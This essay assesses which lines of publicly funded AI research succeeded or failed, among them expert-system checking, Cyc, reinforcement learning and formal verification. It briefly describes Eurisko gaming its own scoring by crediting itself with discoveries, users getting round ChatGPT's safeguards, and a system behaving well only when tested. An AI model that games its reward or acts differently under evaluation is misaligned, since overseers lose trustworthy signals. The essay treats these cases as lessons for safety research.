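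NASA and IBM responded by teaching developers existing methods. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes a four-day workshop that covered more than fifty techniques. Several weeks later, the teachers contacted a small sample of students, who most often said they had not yet had a chance to apply what they had learned.

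The teachers then worked as consultants with two NASA projects. One was a program that monitored the Space Shuttle for electrical failures. Its developers drafted requirements and a design document, but had not started formal testing when the consultants' six to eight months ended. Afterwards, the developers followed the approach less closely than the consultants had hoped. The other project was to assess prototypes for the space station's control centre. None of the prototypes got as far as the assessment of correctness, mainly because the station's design had changed too much by then. French and colleagues called the results "moderately successful at best".

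The consultants saw time as one of the main obstacles, because teams used to quick prototypes needed longer to adopt the methods. No rule required them to keep using the methods after the consultants left. A list of useful inventions can therefore overstate what research achieved. KB-Reducer and COVER found faults wherever people ran them, but most of industry still relied on improvised methods, according to the surveys Preece cites.

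### Why expert systems went out of favour

The checking tools also faced what Preece calls a "moving target". Researchers designed them when most expert systems consisted of rules, but by 1994 developers were increasingly combining rules with other kinds of software. O'Keefe and Preece noticed that companies selling expert-system tools had begun to drop the words "expert" and "knowledge" from their marketing. They thought interest in the technology had visibly waned since the mid-1980s and then partly recovered as businesses found new uses for it.

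Some of the field's pioneers argued about the reasons in a discussion published as the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Ed Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped found two expert-system companies, recalled asking the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to America. The president answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Interviewing experts took a lot of work, and somebody then had to keep the rules up to date.

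Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter about the industry, thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project to give computers common-sense knowledge, disagreed and said the tools had been too hard to use. Customers turned off features they didn't understand, and what remained wasn't worth the cost. Others blamed poor management. Brad Allen, from the company Inference, said early government spending had given the first companies a false idea of their market.

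These explanations come from people defending or regretting their own decisions decades later, and most of them had sold expert systems. But they had different interests and still described problems that a better rule checker wouldn't have solved, such as the difficulty of interviewing experts and of persuading companies that they needed the product.

Unreliability may have played some part in the expert systems industry's decline. The Federal Highway Administration considered the difficulty of checking expert systems a major factor slowing their acceptance in transport. But O'Keefe and Preece wrote that expert systems rarely failed for technical reasons, and that fitting them into an organisation was often harder. On balance, the evidence suggests that better checking might have helped in safety-critical uses but wouldn't have saved the industry as a whole.

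Rule-based programs remained in use in many places after the excitement about expert systems faded, often under another name. In the same discussion, Reid Smith, who had worked with expert systems at the oil services company Schlumberger, described uses including managing Hong Kong's railways and scheduling at the port of Singapore.

### Looking for descendants

The best-documented path leads to business-rule software, which companies use to apply written policies, such as rules about who qualifies for a loan. Harmon said that former expert-system companies supplied this market. Copying rules from a manual was much easier than eliciting them from an expert, so the new products avoided the problem that Feigenbaum had heard about at Fujitsu.

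This shows where the companies came from, but it doesn't by itself show that they brought the checking methods with them. Some business-rule products do look for conflicting, redundant and missing rules, much as the Stanford tool did in 1982. There is also at least one personal link. The Federal Highway Administration's list of checking tools includes one from 1993 by Jan Vanthienen and a colleague, and Vanthienen went on to work on the decision tables that businesses use. Some of the methods therefore probably came from the earlier research, though engineers could easily have reinvented such simple checks.

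Ontology debugging is more distantly related. An ontology is a formal set of definitions that lets computers combine information, for instance by stating that every virus is an infectious agent. A debugger finds the definitions responsible for a contradiction. Several of these tools used a theory of diagnosis that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1987. KB-Reducer used a method by Johan de Kleer for tracking the assumptions behind a conclusion, and de Kleer was working on diagnosis at the same time. The ontology tools and the expert-system checkers seem to share an origin, in which case the ontology tools could have appeared without the checkers.

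Neural-network verification has a similar aim to the expert-system work but uses a different method. A neural network consists of numbers set by training, so it has no written rules for an anomaly checker to compare. Researchers instead try to prove that no input within a given range can make the network produce a forbidden output. Reluplex, an influential tool that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, did this for networks intended to help aircraft avoid collisions. It extended the simplex method, a 1940s technique for solving systems of linear constraints.

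A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The format has roots in the regulation of dangerous industries. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and some AI companies and researchers have since proposed them for advanced AI. Although the format came from outside expert-system research, John Rushby of SRI International has worked in both areas. He studied how to assure AI software for NASA in the late 1980s, and Preece credits him with the idea of minimum competency requirements. He later worked on safety cases and now applies them to AI, and in 2024 he and Robin Bloomfield wrote about how to assure modern AI systems.

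Rushby's career is good evidence that experience passed from one field to the other, but weak evidence that his NASA research was necessary to the later work. He was already an expert on the reliability of computer systems and might have reached the same views without studying expert systems.

### How little did alignment gain?

The case that alignment gained little from the checking methods themselves is fairly strong. These methods need explicit rules, and the main alignment techniques work on networks that have none. RLHF and sparse autoencoders also have well-documented precursors in other fields.

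The case is weaker for the broader ideas. Separating minimum safety from general competence is useful for any system that is hard to specify, and people could have carried that lesson into AI companies without citing a paper on expert systems. Tracing later citations of the ONCOCIN checker, KB-Reducer and COVER would reveal some of these links, but not which ideas engineers at NASA or Boeing took to other jobs.

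Whether this line of research succeeded also depends on which users we count. It led to no alignment technique in use, so it would count as a miss in the hit rate for alignment. Boeing found faults in systems it depended on, so it might reasonably have called the research a modest success.

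## What came of the large symbolic knowledge bases?

Cyc, the best known of these projects, gave a computer tens of millions of hand-written common-sense statements. It found paying customers, but it never learned by reading, which its founder had planned for it to do. Little of it has reached alignment practice by any documented route. Governments paid for only part of Cyc, so we can't simply record it as a failure of publicly funded research.

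Expert systems also had symbolic knowledge bases, made of written rules, but each covered one narrow subject. Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to build a knowledge base of things everybody knows. He liked to show why it was needed with the story of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing around 1983 that almost every branch of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", the lack of common sense.

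### From a first step to a smile

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what Lenat's staff wrote down, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Hardly anyone prints such facts, so the staff looked for what writers leave out. If a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know whose head it is because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, for instance by changing "horses have heads" to "animals have heads".

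They wrote these facts in a logical language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, write "people love their children" in ordinary logical notation as:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Cyc's inference engine combines such rules to answer questions. In Lenat and Marcus's example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The reasoning goes like this:

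1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has accomplished something significant.
3. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

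To reach this conclusion, the engine assumes that the person is not smiling, combines that assumption with the rules until it finds a contradiction, and then rejects the assumption. The steps also serve as an explanation that a user can check line by line.

Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default. Parents love their children, for example, but some don't. This makes long chains of reasoning risky. If each step independently held 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps would hold only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge this danger and say Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long, although many of those steps would be definitions with no exceptions.

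Cyc mostly avoided numerical probabilities. It collected the arguments for and against each answer and used further rules to choose between them. For example, if Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he lives in Vitoria, where Lenat and Marcus say most people mainly speak Basque, Cyc chooses the more specific argument, that he probably speaks Basque.

Cyc's language, CycL, could express almost anything people say, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, but reasoning in such a rich language is very slow. The developers added more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each of which handled one kind of problem quickly. The developers also kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, until they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

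### The plan to learn by reading

Lenat planned for his team to write only the first million or so of Cyc's statements by hand. He thought a program could learn only things close to what it already knew, and these statements would give Cyc enough background to understand ordinary text. From the mid-1990s, it was supposed to acquire most of its knowledge by reading.

By 1995 the team had its million statements, and Lenat wrote that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next decade were "very high". *Cyc*, a critical 2025 essay by Liu based on papers, talks and archived web pages, follows what happened to these hopes. In 2001 Lenat expected Cyc to have 100 million statements by 2007 and, a few years later, to have learned everything humanity knew. By 2016 he was describing Cyc as more or less done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally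 Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was developing a personal assistant with Cyc's knowledge.

In 2023 people were still checking every statement by hand before adding it to Cyc. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc often did not understand language well enough, and certainly not as well as ChatGPT. They suggested that language models could translate English into CycL, Cyc's formal language. GPT-3 was given a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Its translation looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object.

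The rate of progress also suggests that Cyc never began to learn by itself. Lenat's figures for 1995, a million statements from 100 person-years of work, come to 10,000 statements per person-year. Liu's figures for the whole project, about 30 million statements from 2,000 person-years, come to 15,000. A system that was learning by itself should have done far better than that. Liu does estimate that the cost per statement fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This could mean that Cyc had begun to help with its own learning, but Liu points out that the later statements may have been easier to add, because many probably came from business customers who had already written down their rules.

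### What Cyc cost and who paid

Liu puts the total cost at $200 million. Lenat and Marcus's paper also gives the figure of 2,000 person-years and puts the size of the knowledge base at "tens of millions" of statements, but it doesn't give a cost. Liu's total works out to $100,000 per person-year, which is reasonable for salaries and overheads. But the total combines dollars from four decades, apparently without adjusting for inflation, so it is best read as a rough figure.

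For its first decade, Cyc belonged to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies. Lenat spun the project out as a company, Cycorp, at the start of 1995, and Cycorp won its first large government contract in 1996. According to Liu, the military had provided $25 million (42%) of the $60 million the project had cost by 2002. Liu thinks that military and intelligence agencies probably provided half of Cycorp's money before 2010, and that businesses have provided all of it since 2016.

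So the public share of the $200 million was at least an eighth and probably less than half. Even that may overstate how much public money was spent on common-sense knowledge, because agencies often wanted something more specific. One contract, from 2004 to 2008, produced a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. In 2005 Lenat said that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go. Anyone counting failed public research would have to decide how much of Cyc to include.

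Governments can influence privately funded research. American companies set up MCC largely because they feared a Japanese government research programme, and without that programme Cyc might never have found a sponsor.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project is a much clearer case of a public bet. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry began it in 1982 to build computers that could reason logically with large stores of knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. The project spent more than ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million) over about ten years, about twice what Liu thinks Cyc cost over four decades.

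The project produced computers with hundreds of processors that could carry out logical steps very fast. But by then ordinary workstations had become cheap and powerful, and few companies wanted specialised machines. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

A panel of American computer scientists assessed Japanese research on knowledge-based systems for US government agencies and reported in 1993. They thought the Fifth Generation project had achieved its aims for fast logical computing and had trained many researchers, but had done little to advance knowledge-based systems or AI. Ed Feigenbaum, who led the panel, wasn't a neutral judge, because he had sold expert systems and had co-written a 1983 book warning Americans that the project might leave them behind. But he had also staked his reputation on the project's importance, so he had little reason to belittle it afterwards.

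A related Japanese project built an electronic dictionary that Lenat saw as the country's answer to Cyc. He recalled that its most basic division was between things with souls and things without, and that it put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. The developers therefore had to enter twice the fact that trees need water. He used this example to argue that a clumsy set of categories makes a knowledge base longer but doesn't ruin it.

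Cycorp took part in DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme in the late 1990s. The programme was smaller but tested the idea behind Cyc more directly. Its teams had to build systems that answered questions about military and political crises, and could use existing knowledge bases to save time. Paul Cohen and colleagues studied the first year and found that existing knowledge helped, although some kinds helped much more than others. This modestly supports Lenat's belief that common-sense knowledge, once written, could serve many purposes.

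### The case for Cyc

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Marcus, a cognitive scientist who worked with Lenat on his last paper, disagrees. In his obituary of Lenat, who died in 2023, he calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure. He describes it as an experiment that "never fully gelled" but addressed a problem the field still has to solve. He also quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who thinks Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could cover a significant part of common sense.

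In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world. Language models contain such knowledge, but they learn it from text rather than from rules written by people. Lenat could therefore have been right that AI needed this knowledge, even if he was wrong about how to supply it.

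Marcus also points out that Cyc was still in business after 40 years, while Babylon Health and Argo AI, two much more expensive companies, collapsed within about a decade. Cycorp's survival shows that customers continued to find it worth paying, but not that they were paying for common sense. The other two companies are a weak comparison group because Marcus chose them for having failed.

The best evidence comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask for patients with a particular history of heart surgery and Cyc turned the request into a database search. Liu reports Lenat's claim that this took 120,000 new statements, but that 95% of the statements Cyc used in answering questions were already in the knowledge base. If so, the general knowledge helped Cyc answer them. We don't know whether a simpler system without it would have found the same patients.

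Lenat and Marcus describe another project with the clinic, for the US National Library of Medicine. Researchers had found many statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them probably accidental. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation to a protein, then to a chemical reaction, and eventually to weak bones. Such a chain might also predict that the patient had slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. This is an attractive way to combine statistics with logic, but Lenat and Marcus don't report how many explanations held up.

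### Hardly any public tests

Cycorp published so little that it is hard to say more. In 2015 Marcus himself, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Davis wrote the following year that if someone were asked what interesting thing anyone had done with Cyc, they would largely be at a loss for an answer.

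There was at least one public test, in 2003, when a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid three teams, including one from Cycorp, to build programs that could answer questions from part of an advanced high-school chemistry course. All three programs did about as well as a typical student, and Cycorp's did not outperform the others. The result was respectable, but the test showed little about common sense because chemistry problems depend on textbook knowledge.

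Lenat had a better test available. In a 1995 paper, he asked how a program could tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and how the answer changes when "feared" becomes "advocated". He often cited such puzzles as a test of real understanding, and researchers later turned puzzles like this into a benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of the questions right. These models may have exploited patterns in the wording, as critics argued, but Liu found no published score for Cyc to compare with theirs.

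Outsiders might have tested Cyc themselves if they had been able to use all of it. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in the early 2000s and withdrew it in 2017, saying that people had mistaken the fragment for all of Cyc. A fuller version for researchers closed later. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception of Cyc outside the company as "lukewarm" and suggests that its closed nature may have been one reason.

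Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether Cyc succeeded, because customers may have benefited in ways they never disclosed. But a company that has spent decades looking for buyers has a strong reason to publicise striking results, so the lack of publicised ones is at least some evidence that Cyc had few.

### Knowledge graphs

If Cyc has influenced how developers make AI systems behave, it most likely did so through knowledge graphs. These store facts as links between things, such as "Austin" – "is in" – "Texas", and search engines use very large ones to answer questions.

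Cyc's influence on later work is partly documented. Marcus quotes Muktha Ananda, a director at Google, who said that Lenat's work on Cyc was "a great source of inspiration" for her own work on knowledge graphs. R. V. Guha is also a strong personal link. He helped lead Cyc and wrote a book about it with Lenat, then went on to help create RDF, a standard format for facts on the web, and Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines.

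But the knowledge graphs that industry adopted look more like the early version of Cyc than the later one. Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc began with a similar structure and abandoned it because it couldn't express enough. Researchers had also been representing knowledge as networks since the 1960s, so knowledge graphs would probably have appeared without Cyc.

The large symbolic knowledge bases are also only loosely connected to alignment. Some developers let a language model look up facts in a knowledge graph so that it makes fewer false statements, which helps it act as users intend. But a model can also look up facts in ordinary documents, without a symbolic knowledge base.

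### Ethical rules in logic

Some researchers have tried to write ethics as explicit rules that a program can reason about, and at least one of these efforts has a well-documented link to Cyc. Forbus told Marcus that his group had used Cyc's representations for decades. The group's MoralDM, a 2008 program that modelled how people make moral decisions, drew on part of Cyc's knowledge base. More recently, Taylor Olson and Forbus proposed moral axioms to protect a program from people who deliberately teach it bad norms.

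That is alignment research, and it descends from Cyc. However, there is no public sign that the companies behind the main chatbots use logical axioms of this kind to control them. One difficulty is that moral rules have many exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a doctor who causes pain by resetting a dislocated shoulder. They wanted Cyc's methods for exceptions and contexts to handle such cases, but they report no test of how well this works.

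### Written principles in training

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022, resembles Cyc more loosely. Developers write a list of principles in ordinary English. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, and the developers train it on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replace many of the human ones in RLHF.

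Lenat and Marcus also wanted an AI system to have a core "constitution" of ethical principles, which everyone it affected could inspect. Their paper appeared in July 2023, seven months after Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, so it can't be the source of Anthropic's method, though a historian who relied on resemblance might trace that method to Cyc. Lenat could have influenced Anthropic through earlier work, but no documented link to Cyc has been found. Anthropic presented its method as a development of RLHF, and the idea of giving machines written laws was already familiar from Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s.

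In Cyc, a principle would be a logical statement that the inference engine applied directly, and a user could see exactly where it entered an argument. Anyone can read constitutional AI's published principles, but training turns them into changes in a neural network that nobody can read in the same way. Constitutional AI also depends on a model that can already apply a vague principle written in English, which Cyc never could.

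### An older program with a longer reach

Lenat's most visible contribution to alignment may come from Eurisko, a program he wrote before Cyc. Eurisko generated rules of thumb and scored each one by how useful it had been. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

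Lenat found the trick hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't alter it. AI safety researchers now cite the incident as an early case of specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The example helps explain the problem, but Lenat's solution was specific to his program, and no main alignment technique derives from it.

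## When can a line of research be counted as failed?

We can call a line of research failed only as of a particular date and by a stated standard, because people have dismissed research that later succeeded. A list of failures can therefore also be biased, since it may include lines that haven't had enough time to succeed.

### Reinforcement learning in 1990

Someone assessing reinforcement learning in 1990, thirteen years after the Air Force first paid for it, would have found progress reports, dissertations by Sutton and Anderson, a much-admired demonstration of pole balancing and few citations. There was no product, and most machine learning researchers preferred other approaches. An assessor looking for a technique in use would have recorded a failure.

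A more patient assessor might have noticed that the algorithms worked on test problems. But many lines of research that later failed probably looked just as promising after thirteen years, so in 1990 nobody could yet tell whether this one would succeed. Two years later, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best human players.

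Barto's article in Communications of the ACM includes a chart of his citations, which stay low for years and then climb faster and faster. The chart covers everything he wrote or co-wrote, including the textbook he and Sutton published in 1998 and expanded in 2018, so some of the climb reflects the textbook's popularity. Some also reflects the growth of the whole field. The chart is good evidence that an early citation count would have misled an assessor, but weaker evidence of how much the research of the 1980s contributed later.

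### Neural networks in 1971

Experts dismissed neural networks more openly. The perceptron, an early neural network from the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake.

A single unit of this kind can't learn some very simple rules. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit then has to satisfy four conditions:

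1. Neither input is on, so the answer is no: 0 ≤ t
2. Only the first is on, so the answer is yes: a > t
3. Only the second is on, so the answer is yes: b > t
4. Both are on, so the answer is no: a + b ≤ t

Conditions 2 and 3 mean that a + b is more than 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b must be more than t. This contradicts condition 4, so no choice of weights will work.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a middle layer of units solves the problem in the example. One unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and the output unit outputs yes if only the first of these fires. But nobody at the time had a dependable way to train networks with several layers.

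Minsky and Papert (1971) wrote in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that there might be no algorithm that could train such networks through a series of small local improvements. They were "inclined to suspect that this difficulty is fundamental", but admitted they couldn't prove it. In the same passage, they criticised learning models that used reinforcement and described psychologists' theories of learning, "from Pavlov on", as so inadequate that it was hard to discuss them seriously. Barto traces the basic ideas of reinforcement learning to those theories, so Minsky and Papert had dismissed ancestors of both the neural networks and the reinforcement learning in RLHF. DARPA (then ARPA) and NSF had helped fund their research.

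In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which makes many small adjustments to the weights, could train networks with middle layers. Backpropagation doesn't guarantee the best solution, so Minsky and Papert were right that the perceptron's guarantee was hard to extend, but they were wrong to suspect that nothing useful could replace it. In a later interview, Minsky still held that multi-layer networks had not escaped the original limits, and he called the opposite belief a "false rumor".

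Minsky and Papert also had a stake in the outcome, because their laboratory worked on symbolic AI, the rival approach. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert later retold the dispute as a joking fairy tale in which he and Minsky were huntsmen sent to kill neural networks so that symbolic AI could keep DARPA's money. Olazaran (1996) makes a similar point seriously in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. He argues that the view that researchers had to abandon neural networks took hold because symbolic AI had become the established approach, and that people rewrote the history after neural networks revived.

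These two cases are also subject to survivorship bias. We remember them because the research was later revived, so they don't show that early dismissals are usually wrong. A fairer test would take every approach that experts rejected in 1971 and count how many have since succeeded. Minsky and Papert's laboratory had also avoided machine translation, which neural networks now do well, but we didn't choose their report at random.

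### Five outcomes

"Failed" covers several situations. If a line of research is still running and is younger than comparable lines were when they succeeded, it has no outcome yet, and an assessor should record it as open. For any other line, the assessor can use the first description in the table that fits.

| Outcome | What must be true | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Technique in use | AI developers use it to make systems act as intended, and documents, code or people connect it to the line | The connection turns out to be only a resemblance |
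| Use in another field | The same, but for a different purpose | AI developers adopt it for alignment |
| Useful negative result | The line showed that an approach fails under stated conditions, and others changed their plans as a result | The conditions turn out to be narrower than people thought, which makes the line dormant |
| Dormant | Work has stopped because of a known obstacle, and enough survives for someone to resume it | Someone removes the obstacle, and a new attempt either works or fails |
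| Ended with no trace found | Work has stopped, and a search found none of the above | A wider search finds a user, a result or an obstacle that has since gone |

In 1975, research on neural networks with several layers was dormant for lack of a training method, and anyone who found one could have built on the published work. An assessor could easily have recorded a negative result instead, by treating Minsky and Papert's suspicion about these networks as proven. Their theorems are a negative result only for the restricted machines they studied.

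Cyc and the checkers for expert systems both belong under "use in another field", but they still count as misses in the hit rate for alignment.

The last label depends on how thoroughly the assessor searched. Someone who searches only citations will find fewer traces than someone who also interviews engineers, so the assessor should state where they searched.

### Lines that are still young

Outcomes that nobody can know yet are called censored. In an invented example, an investigator follows twenty lines of research. Ten began forty years ago and have produced two successes. The other ten began eight years ago and have produced none. The raw hit rate is 10% across all twenty lines, but 20% among the ten mature ones.

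The 10% figure counts every young line as a failure, although a line that needs twenty years can't succeed in eight. The 20% figure avoids this mistake by excluding the young lines, but this also excludes the evidence that none of them succeeded quickly.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for the same problem, counts each line for as long as the investigator has watched it. At each success, the investigator calculates the fraction of lines still under observation that remain without one, then multiplies the fractions. Suppose the successes came in years 6 and 25. In year 6 the investigator has data on all twenty lines, and 19/20 remain without a success. In year 25 the investigator has data on only nine older lines that had not yet succeeded, and 8/9 remain. The estimated chance of no success in forty years is 19/20 × 8/9, or 84%, so the hit rate is about 16%.

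| When the two successes came | Chance of no success in forty years | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both before year 8 | 19/20 × 18/19 = 90% | 10% |
| One in year 6, one in year 25 | 19/20 × 8/9 = 84% | 16% |
| Both after year 8 | 9/10 × 8/9 = 80% | 20% |

So either simple rate can be right, depending on how long successes take. Even the better method assumes that the young lines will follow the same timetable as the old ones. They might succeed sooner because computers have improved, or they might do worse if earlier researchers took the easier problems. The assumption also fails if a sponsor cancelled the young lines in year 8 because they looked hopeless. None of these estimates is precise with so few lines, since two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

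Forty years may not be long enough either. A forty-year period starting with the first Air Force grant in 1977 would have ended in 2017, the year Christiano and colleagues published their paper on human feedback and five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Formal verification

Formal verification is probably the hardest current case to classify, because it is well established in some industries but its value for AI safety is still uncertain. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Testing a sorting program on a thousand lists shows that it works on those lists, whereas a proof covers all lists. But if the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

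Engineers already use these methods in systems such as aircraft controllers and medical devices, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which warns that the guarantees are only as good as the mathematical model behind them. The main obstacle to wider use has been labour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that few software engineers could use the tools and that producing verified software took an enormous amount of work.

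AI may be removing that obstacle. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, wrote machine-checked proofs for three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its developers published the method in November 2025. DeepSeek released a similar system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in April 2025. Finding a proof is hard, but a small, trusted program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The developers trained both systems with reinforcement learning, a line of research that an assessor might have written off in 1990 and that is now helping to revive another.

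These systems prove statements that someone has already written in formal language. An AI system that acts in the world presents a harder problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed three components for it:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
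3. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model might describe how electricity flows, and the specification might set a maximum yearly chance of a blackout. The verifier would then have to show that the system keeps the chance of a blackout within that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this much confidence. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. These are good reasons to want proofs, but they don't show that anyone can write the world model or the specification.

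That second obstacle remains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research aims but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It observes that a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations of plain language into formal specifications are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning. A proof built on a mistranslation gives false assurance. The lack of written requirements had also held back efforts to check expert systems.

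There may also be a theoretical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some cases will contain more information than a given verification system can handle, however much computing power it has. People could easily read too much into this negative result, as they did with Minsky and Papert's theorems. It limits what one system can certify across all possible cases, but engineers can still design particular programs to be easy to verify.

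### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into testing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work through a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that developers should deploy it only that way.

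ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning research to support this plan, but cancelled that part in late 2025 and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director by the time of the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds there that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

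The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A separate team will attack the verified software to look for weaknesses. ARIA is still inviting proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the next deadline as 31 October 2026. In that notice, the idea that AI can make such proofs practical at scale is a hypothesis to test.

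The cancelled part does not count as a failed line of research, because ARIA stopped it before the main research began. The wider programme is still open, since it runs until the end of 2027, but its direction has changed. ARIA is now testing whether AI can help verify software, and success at that would not show that anyone can prove a general-purpose AI system safe.

### Does a revival vindicate the older research?

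A revival vindicates older research only if the new work uses what the older researchers produced. Ammann says the programme builds on decades of progress in several fields, including proof assistants, which are software that helps people write and check proofs. Her reading list includes CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, a verified core for an operating system. It also includes HACMS, a DARPA programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher led HACMS and now runs ARIA, so she also connects the two programmes.

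This earlier research deserves some of the credit if the new projects succeed. But it already had uses, so their success would not be the revival of a failed line of research. Under the rule in the table, formal verification counts as in use in another field.

There is weaker evidence that research on checking expert systems led to the current work. Lockheed's EVA, which translated programs into logic and tried to prove things about them, sounds similar, but none of the seventeen items on Ammann's reading list comes from that research. A short reading list can't rule out every influence. Still, unless other evidence turns up, the two lines share only an aim and a name, so success for one shouldn't count as success for the other.

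Formal verification would count as an alignment technique in use only if a developer deployed an AI system whose behaviour depended on verified rules or components, and there was a documented link to the earlier research. The nearest candidate is runtime monitoring, in which a program checks an AI agent's actions while the agent works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes this as the only approach it surveys with demonstrated use in production, although the guarantees cover only one step or a few. The survey also cites a study in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to the task being completed safely. Verified software that only confines an agent would be a more doubtful case, because it limits the damage the agent can do without making the agent act as intended.

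### Two objections

One objection is that, under this approach, no line of research could ever be counted as failed. A supporter can always call a line dormant and ask for another twenty years. The request can sound reasonable because neural networks and reinforcement learning both revived after dormant periods.

Evaluators should set a deadline before looking at the results, based on how long comparable lines took, and count any line without a success by then as failed. A later success can change the verdict without making the earlier one a mistake. With a deadline of 25 years, reinforcement learning would have counted as a failure for alignment in 2002, although it was in use in another field, and as a success by the end of 2022. Supporters who call a line dormant should also have to name the obstacle, and "it needs more time" doesn't qualify.

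Delay also makes a success less valuable. If we value future benefits 3% less for each year of delay, a benefit of $1 billion in forty years is worth about $296 million today. A very late success therefore improves the hit rate as much as an early one but adds much less to the return.

The other objection is that value to another field should count. The public paid for the research and benefits from safer aircraft as well as better chatbots. Counting formal verification as a failure because AI developers don't yet use it for alignment would make public science look less productive than it was.

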